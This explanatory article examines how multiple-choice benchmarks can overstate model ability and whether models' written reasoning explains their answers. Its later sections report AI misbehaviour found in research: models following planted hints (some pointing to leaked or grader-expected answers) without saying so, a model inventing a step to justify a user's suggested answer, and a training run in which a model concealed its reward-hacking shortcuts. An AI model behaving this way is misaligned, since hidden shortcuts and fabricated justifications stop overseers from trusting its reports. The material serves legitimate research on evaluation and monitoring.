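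A trained classifier shows that the clues exist, but not that other models use them. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same Qwen3-4B without training it for the task, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

### What do models gain from seeing the options first?

Options can also help a model that has read the question. If it can't solve an equation, it can put each option into the equation and see which one fits. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this gain for 27 models on 15 benchmarks by asking the questions with and without options. They used the guessing formula to predict how well a model should do with options, given its score without them. For four options,

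```
predicted = 0.25 + 0.75 × accuracy without options
excess    = accuracy with options − predicted
```

For example, a model that gets 50% without options should get 62.5% with them. If it gets 85%, the excess is 22.5 points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and nearly every model beat its predicted score. OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% without options, which made its predicted score 83%, so it could beat that prediction by at most 17 points. When a strong model beats its predicted score by only a little, that may therefore only mean it had little room to improve.

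A model may make a small error and then pick the option closest to its own answer. This accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Strict grading may explain some of the rest. Raman and colleagues compared free answers with the key using a program that marked an answer wrong if it had extra, incorrect digits, so the models may have known somewhat more than their scores without options suggest.

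A model can answer the train question by subtracting 50 minutes from each answer option until it gets 3:40. This is still computing, but most users don't supply a list of answers to check. Raman and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

A two-stage test separates finding an answer from checking the options. The model first reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and must output a letter at once. Scores on this test tracked performance without options well. The test doesn't suit models that always reason before they answer, because they start reasoning again once the options appear. Raman and colleagues avoided this problem with Qwen3 by switching off its reasoning for the second stage.

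Adding harder wrong options was a less reliable remedy. Most models gained less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but reasoning models still gained more on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU. This seems to conflict with the classifier's result. The results probably differ because the classifier could learn from many examples what MMLU-Pro's wrong options look like, while a prompted model sees only one list of options at a time.

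### What happens if the right option disappears?

A model may also have seen a public benchmark's questions and answers in training. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tried to detect this by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct answer. They argue that a model can't choose it by recalling an association between question and answer, and has to reject every other option. They tested models on MMLU and on a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that had never been public. The table gives accuracy in each test's original language.

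| Model | MMLU | MMLU, right option replaced | Private test | Private test, right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

Across all the models, accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and 50% on the private test. Sánchez Salido and colleagues took this difference as a sign that models had memorised some of MMLU, but it could equally come from differences between the two exams. They also expected smaller drops on translated questions, which models are less likely to have seen, and they report finding them. However, their average drops were slightly larger on the translated questions. Accuracy fell by 58.4% on MMLU translated into Spanish against 56.9% in the original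 English, and by 50.2% on the private test translated into English against 49.8% in the original Spanish.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% that guessing would give. Avoiding the new option, "none of the others", can explain a score that low, but forgetting the answers can't. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from exams that this option is seldom right. In their modified test it is always right, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. The test therefore partly measures whether a model favors or avoids that phrase.

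Raman and colleagues avoided this by using "none" to replace the right option in a quarter of four-option questions and a wrong option in the rest. DeepSeek-R1-70B chose "none" in 58% of the questions where that was the right answer and in 6% of those where it was not, which suggests that the model used the option selectively rather than avoiding it in general.

In medicine, a benchmark score may influence whether a hospital uses a model. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same replacement in 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and had a clinician check the results. On the 68 questions that passed, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini, and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. DeepSeek-R1's drop of 8.8 points amounts to six questions, with a confidence interval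 of about 3 to 19 points.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is unchanged, but I don't think that follows. In the original version, the model only needs to find the best option. In the new one, it has to decide that every remaining option is bad enough to reject, which is harder even for someone who has never seen the question.

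The right answer in a medical exam is often only somewhat better than another option. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) describes a question about a patient on the blood thinner warfarin. The right answer is to withhold that evening's dose, but another option is to lower the daily dose. If "none of the others" replaced the right answer, a sensible candidate might choose the lower dose instead. Almost a third of the MedQA questions failed the clinician's check, whereas Sánchez Salido and colleagues screened over 13,000 MMLU questions with a script that looked for incompatible wording. Some of their altered questions may therefore have had a defensible answer that the key counts as wrong.

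If models compare options instead of judging each one separately, they should have the most trouble where the answer is a matter of degree. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues found that scores dropped by 30 to 50% across 28 models when "none of the above" was right. The drop was only 14.6% in mathematical reasoning, but 48.1% in business ethics. A model that has computed 4:30 as the answer can see that 4:30 isn't in the list, but there is no similar calculation for the most ethical of four policies.

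Scores also depend on how plausible the wrong options are. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every right choice from its lists and added "none of the above". When the remaining choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models picked "none" 93 to 100% of the time. With the original wrong choices, the rate was 79 to 88% for HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and 7 to 37% for a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes the behavior in its title as the explanation. It found large drops in accuracy even on questions where reordering the options had not changed the model's answer.

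People may have similar difficulties. Sánchez Salido and colleagues had no human comparison, but *Wait, that's not an option* tested people and models on questions with no valid answer and found that both tended to follow the instruction to choose one. Models with further training to be helpful did this more than base models. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced a random option with "None of the above" to make benchmarks harder, and they make no claim about memory. The change lowered the scores of 18 open models by an average of 12.1 points.

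A model can also pass the replacement test from memory. If it remembers that the train arrives at 4:30, it can notice that 4:30 is missing and choose "none of the others" without doing the sum. The size of the drop in score therefore doesn't show whether the model memorised the answers. When the answer follows from facts in the question, such as the length of the journey, changing those facts is a better test.

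Many questions have no number to change, but examiners can instead write questions about something absent from models' training data. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues invented an organ called the Glianorex and used language models to write textbooks and exam questions about it. A model that does well without the textbooks can't be recalling facts about the organ, but it could be using clues in the options, especially since a language model wrote them.

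### Why might a score be too low?

A model can know the right answer to a question but fail to choose its letter. The 7-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla family did better when Lieberum and colleagues scored the option texts instead of the letters, and several small models lost many points when the labels changed. These are failures of symbol binding, the ability to link each option to its label, and they make a low score from a small model hard to interpret.

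The score also depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. Comparing the probabilities of the four letters as the first token works well if the reply begins with one of them, but models trained for conversation often begin with a sentence. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 90%, "A" 4% and "B" 3%. The evaluator records "A", even though the model might have gone on to write "The train arrives at 4:30, so the answer is B."

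*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scoring with the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, and found that first-token scoring heavily misrepresented those answers. It was also more sensitive to prompt format and showed more selection bias. The mismatch can raise a model's score as well as lower it. For example, a model may be about to refuse a question on a sensitive topic, but the evaluator still records a letter.

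*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the experimenters altered the questions. Among the models tested, only Mistral's first-token and written answers matched, and the two were about equally stable. The scoring method may therefore have caused some of the sensitivity to option order that earlier studies reported, at least in models that don't normally reply with a bare letter. Raman and colleagues reduced the problem by telling models to write only one letter.

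### Grading answers without options

An evaluator can avoid the trouble with options by leaving them out, but must then recognise a right answer in any wording. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model checks whether the free-form answer means the same as the reference answer. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem. For the train question, it only has to recognise that "half past four" means 4:30.

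To compare grading methods, they needed to know which free answers were really right. They started with hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions whose answers a program can check, and measured agreement with Scott's π:

```
π = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)
```

If two graders each mark half of the answers as correct and agree on 90% of them, chance agreement is 50% and π is 0.8. The table compares each method's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B with the program's.

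| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option text with the highest probability | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B comparing the free answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 comparing the free answer with the reference | 0.98 |

Most of the scoring errors in ordinary multiple choice were questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50% against 52%), but the two methods often gave different results on individual questions, so a method can get the average right while scoring many questions wrongly.

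The comparison favours answer matching because the program and the matcher grade the same free answer, while the multiple-choice score comes from a separate reply to a different prompt. Even a perfectly fair multiple-choice test would sometimes disagree with the program, because a model can solve a problem once and fail the next time. The π of 0.26 therefore reflects more than the format's flaws. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with and without a reference is fairer, since both rows are based on the same answers.

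In subjects where a program can't check the answers, people graded 800 replies from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models that match replies to reference answers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The human graders also relied on the reference answers, so a mistake in the answer key would cause errors in both sets of grades.

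Removing the answer options lowered scores on GPQA Diamond by more than about 20 points for the models tested, and the best model scored about 60%. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up in the rankings, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune their commercial models for conversation, where questions come without answer options.

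### Why keep the options?

Answer matching needs questions that make sense without the answer options and have only one right answer. "Which of the following is true?" meets neither requirement. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the questions as unsuitable, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. They compared both formats on this filtered set, because if they had used the full set for multiple choice, a change in ranking could have come partly from the different mix of questions.

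A developer could also learn to fool a matching model, for instance by training a model to give vague answers or several at once. These tricks don't work on multiple-choice questions, which a script grades by comparing two letters. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a matching model can be fooled this way, and they recommend reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the matching model's score.

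Cost is a weaker argument for multiple choice than it used to be. Averaged over 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they were given options. They tended to solve the problem first, then start again or go through the options one by one if their answer was not listed.

When choosing between models, their ranking may matter more than their exact scores. In *Check The Scoreboard*, neither penalties for wrong answers nor marks for well-judged confidence changed the ranking much, but letting the model try again after each wrong answer did. On a four-option question, this scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second and 1/3 on the third. The resulting ranking was often closer than one based on plain accuracy to users' votes on LLM Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. Evaluators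 can therefore make an existing benchmark more informative without writing new questions, though repeated attempts cost more to run.

Some newer benchmarks ask for short answers and grade them against a reference. BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts online, uses this format, and Humanity's Last Exam mixes it with multiple choice. Medical benchmarks still commonly use lettered options, but designers have begun to change other parts of the tests. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that can generate new questions, which makes memorising old ones less useful. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* adds over 15,000 questions and four structural changes meant to reduce guessing and bias, and reports that these design choices strongly affected the scores of 21 models.

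### Checking a score

Suppose a developer reports that a model got 70% on 200 four-option questions. These checks would show how much of that the model can work out:

1. Find out whether the evaluator read the first token or the written answer. If it was the first token, compare the two on a sample of questions before using the score.
2. Correct for guessing. With four live options, 70% gives a k of 60%. With only 200 questions, chance alone puts a margin of about 6 points either side of the 70%, and about 8 either side of the 60%.
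3. Run the test again without the questions. If the model gets 40% from the options alone, use 40% as its chance of a lucky answer, which lowers k to 50%.
4. Remove the options from the questions that make sense without them, and grade the answers against a reference. If the model gets 45% on these, guessing would raise it to about 59% with four options. If it scored 70% on the same questions with options, the other 11 points came from seeing them.
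5. Change the facts so that a different answer becomes right. Where that isn't possible, use new questions of similar difficulty that no one has published. A clear fall on either suggests that the model had memorised some of the originals.
6. Rotate the options and count the answers that change, with a repeat of the original order as a baseline if the model samples its replies.
7. Compare the test with the intended use. A model that will pick a diagnosis code from a fixed list needs to be good at choosing from a list, and the score with options is the relevant one. For a model that will answer patients' questions, the score without options is closer to the job.

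## Does the reasoning a model writes explain the option it picks?

Most leading models can write out their reasoning before they answer. On the train question, a model might write, "The train leaves at 3:40, and 50 minutes later it is 4:30, which is option B." The letter "B" is then already in the model's own text, so the model can give its final answer by retrieval, with a copying head moving the letter to the output.

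Copying the letter from the written reasoning does no harm if the model used that reasoning to work out the answer. But the model may have selected "B" before it wrote anything, or a hint in the prompt may have determined its choice, and the text could be the same in all three cases. Researchers call stated reasoning (also known as a chain of thought, or CoT) faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

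### Where the final answer comes from

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, traced how Llama-2 7B uses the text it generates. Their problems contain invented words, so the model can't rely on facts from its training. In one, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. It answers in short sentences, stating that Max is a lempus, that he is therefore a tumpus, and that he is therefore bright.

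Dutta and colleagues divided this output into ten steps of three kinds: deciding which fact to use, copying it from the question, and inferring something new, such as "Max is a tumpus". A decision comes before each copy because the model has to choose what to copy. The attention heads they found for each kind of step overlapped heavily, although they had expected separate groups, and the heads identified for inference could also handle decisions and copying. The model therefore doesn't seem to have separate circuits for deciding and copying, and the order of the steps comes from how the researchers broke down the task.

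The attention heads that wrote a step's answer into the output were all in the second half of the model. Some took the answer from the question, some from the text the model had already written, and some from the solved examples at the start of the prompt. Heads that read the model's own text appeared at both inference steps, so later steps did use what the model had written earlier, but that text wasn't the only source of the answer. These results come from a small, old model, and they are better evidence of which sources it used than of how much each contributed.

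### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

If a model's answer doesn't depend on the reasoning it writes, that reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed this by planting a bias in multiple-choice prompts. In one version, the right answer to every solved example was "A", and in another, the prompt suggested an answer. Both biases changed the models' answers, but the written explanations gave other reasons. The experimenters controlled these biases, unlike the letter preferences that models show unprompted, so they could compare answers with and without them.

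The design tests whether the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer, an assumption that *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* sets out as a diagram. The experiment refutes this assumption, but it doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA. They then measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

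Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond. For each model and question, the procedure was:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the three wrong options at random, and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. Count the hint as used if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted option.
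4. For those cases only, ask another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

| What the hint tells the model | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
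| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong option to "A". It changed 186 answers, a small number, and an ordinary preference for "A" could explain some of those.

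The definition of "used" includes some coincidences. Any change to the prompt can change the answer when the model is nearly undecided, and an answer that changes for a reason unrelated to the hint can still switch to the hinted option, since it is one of only three others. The hint then had no influence for the model to acknowledge, but an explanation that doesn't mention it is still counted as unfaithful.

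Whether a model has acknowledged a hint is also a matter of judgement. Young tried a second method, which searched the reasoning for certain phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The overall acknowledgement rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A model can mention the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided its answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's main judge, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The percentages are therefore hard to compare between studies.

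All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which may also affect how often models acknowledge them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave this way, they may be least likely to acknowledge a hint when it gives them the right answer, which is also when a benchmark score would not show that they used it.

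People who see only a model's final reply learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts mentioned it and 0% of the final replies did. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission. A simpler explanation is that a final reply usually gives the answer with a short justification and leaves out the rest of the reasoning.

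### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A hint can also shape the steps a model writes. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4, which matched the user's answer.

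Claude had no practical way to calculate that cosine. The correct value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way. To find out where the 0.8 came from, Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph, which maps how features inside the model contribute to an output. In the graph, the 0.8 traced back to the user's suggested answer of 4. The model had worked backward from that 4, using the upcoming multiplication by 5, to find the number that would produce it. When the problem instead used the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, the graph matched the written steps.

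The model did some computation here, since getting 0.8 from 4 and 5 requires division. But it worked backward from the answer to find a step that would justify it, while the text presented that step as how the model reached the answer. Someone who checked only whether the last line followed from the one before would find nothing wrong.

Working backward from the options can be sound, because a wrong option fails the check. But in the cosine example, the model adjusted the only number that could have revealed a mistake.

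### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning matters by changing it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they had a different model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.

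In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find what percentage of the whole population has at least four. The model correctly wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose "D". When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued to 6%, which was not among the options. It then wrote that the answer was therefore "C", 4.67%, and gave "C" as its final answer. The altered text clearly influenced the choice, although 4.67% doesn't follow from it.

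The table shows five of the tasks. The score in the last two columns is roughly the average share of answers that differed from the original, across all the places where Lanham and colleagues made the change.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
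| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC-Easy | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on algebra but fewer than 10% on school science. Much of this difference is unavoidable. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, the two answers can differ on at most 8% of questions, however much the model relies on its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* makes a related objection and questions whether Lanham and colleagues' findings about model size extend beyond one family of models.

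Written reasoning changed many of the model's answers on LogiQA but raised accuracy by only one point, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag. The reasoning can therefore determine which option a model picks without making that option more likely to be correct.

Two further tests suggest that accuracy rose on the other tasks because of the content of the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots gave no benefit, so the model wasn't just using the extra tokens to compute silently. Having another model paraphrase the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit didn't depend on a code hidden in the exact wording.

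If the answer stays the same after part of the reasoning is cut, the result is harder to interpret, because reasoning repeats itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a model could often recover the right answer from other steps after the experimenters altered or removed an important one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that cutting the text just before the probability of the answer jumped still left enough for the model to reach the same answer. In the train question, the model could redo the sum if the line giving 4:30 were removed.

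Readers can't reliably spot the important steps either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step's importance by how much adding it raises the probability of the model's final answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences in which the model checked itself looked equally important, but one raised that probability by 0.42 and the other had no such effect. Steps with a large effect were fairly rare.

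### Is the answer fixed before the reasoning starts?

Instead of changing the text, researchers can track when the answer becomes readable in the model's internal states. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, and on GPQA Diamond. They compared three ways of predicting the final letter from an unfinished piece of reasoning:

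- A probe reads the model's states at all the tokens so far. Ordinary probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance.
- A forced answer cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose a letter at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and says which option the model has committed to, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were already accurate near the start of the text, long before the monitor could name the option. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved as the text went on. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between the rates at which the internal method's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise. A value near 0 means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model settles on it.

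| Model | Method compared with the monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

Reasoning is called "performative" when the model is already confident but keeps writing as though it were still deciding. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer had been above 90% since the end of the prompt. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

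Other responses showed a real change of mind. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe was not confident throughout as in those where it was. But they didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction, so they are better evidence that the model was unsure about the question than that a given sentence changed its mind.

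"Performative" may be too harsh a word. A model that knows the answer, checks it against the other options and finds no mistake would produce the same pattern. The monitor was also told not to name an option until the text had committed to one, so it would lag behind even an honest comparison of four options. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. The later text therefore made little difference to most answers, but it seems to have corrected a few.

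Other studies also find that much of the text comes after the decision, but they differ on how much the earlier part contributes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models typically move from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Cutting the reasoning there made it up to 55% shorter with almost no effect on performance. The steps before that point may still have produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives those steps a smaller role, attributing the gains from larger models and from written reasoning mainly to a strong leaning towards the answer before the first step.

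Difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's results varied with model size as well as subject. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the text, while in the full model it was accurate almost immediately. A smaller model may have to work through a question that a larger one can simply recall.

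### Can reasoning be informative if it omits the hint?

Suppose a model changes its answer to the train question from "B" to "C" after reading that a professor prefers "C". It might write that 3:40 plus 50 minutes is 4:40 and never mention the professor. Anyone who checks the sum will notice that it is wrong, so the written reasoning is useful even though it leaves out the cause of the mistake.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint and, conversely, that a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes several ways an unmentioned hint could act, such as causing a blatantly illogical step or slightly biasing many sentences. To tell these apart, the experimenters have the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and record how the distribution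 of final answers changes. If the hint acts through the sentences, then those sentences are part of the explanation, even if they leave out why the model wrote them.

The most detailed reply to the hint experiments is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It points out that a model can use a simple hint such as "the answer is A" within a single token's pass through the layers, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. To see what happens when a hint does need written reasoning, METR made 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

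METR also dropped the multiple-choice format, because a model that picks the hinted letter may have guessed. It used maths problems with whole-number answers instead, and kept those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue. If the model then answered correctly when given the clue, it had almost certainly used it. The tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen 3 model.

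In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have hidden what it did. But the standard was looser than in the earlier studies, because a run passed if the text mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of decoding it. A model could say it saw the numbers in a dream and still pass if it wrote out the arithmetic. When METR required the text to mention the clue, models often failed even on complex clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

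METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. o3 recognised 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. The reliability of a flag also depends on how common clue use is. If one run in a hundred used a clue, only about a fifth of the flagged runs would have used one.

The two sets of results support a consistent reading of benchmarks. A hint that names a letter is about the easiest kind for a model to use without mentioning it, so the planted-hint experiments show models close to their least transparent. When an answer takes more steps than the model can manage without writing, some of those steps have to appear in the text.

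That argument assumes that models can do only limited work between written tokens, and new designs may weaken it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If models can do more of their reasoning this way, fewer tasks will require them to write out their steps.

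### Training can make the reasoning less informative

Trying to fix bad reasoning by penalising it during training can go wrong. In a small training run at Google, for example, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. But solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start,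 which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

The run was not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, draws attention to the figures and notes that Gemini models have been better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Such control would make it easier for a model to learn to leave things out of its reasoning.

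*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe on the model's internal states to filter out performative reasoning during training. On coding problems, the rate of such reasoning fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, and accuracy rose or fell depending on the measure used. On MMLU-Redux, the rate fell from 1.6% to 0.8% with no change in accuracy. The starting rate of 1.6% is far below the 41% of responses (215 of 522) in which DeepSeek-R1 was confident throughout. Studies evidently define "performative" differently, so neither figure is a general rate. Training against a probe also carries a risk similar to the one Google ran into, since the model might learn to avoid detection by the probe without changing how it reasons.

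### When is stated reasoning evidence of computing?

If a model gives its letter and then explains it, the explanation can't have helped produce the letter, because tokens can't influence earlier ones. The explanation may still be an accurate account of how the model chose, but showing this requires separate evidence.

Reasoning written before the answer letter is better evidence of how the model chose that letter if the model does badly without it. A current model can add 50 minutes to 3:40 without writing anything, so its explanation of that sum is weak evidence of how it got "B". The same model gets a journey with five connections right only when it writes out each arrival time, so its answer there probably depends partly on the written times.

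An experimenter could test this by changing one of the early times, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. If the second train arrives 10 minutes later in the altered text but every connection can still be made, the final answer should stay the same. If the delay causes a missed connection, the answer should change to the option that fits the later train. A model whose answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning would give the same answer in both cases. Changing only the final time is much less informative, because the model could just copy the new time, as the small models did in the planted-number experiment.

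A model that passes this test may still have started from a suggested answer. Claude's final 4 did follow from its 0.8, and the only error was where the 0.8 came from. The experimenter therefore also needs to remove any hint from the prompt, or change it so that it suggests another option, and see whether the intermediate times change. If the times change to fit the hint while the facts of the journey stay the same, the model is computing a justification.
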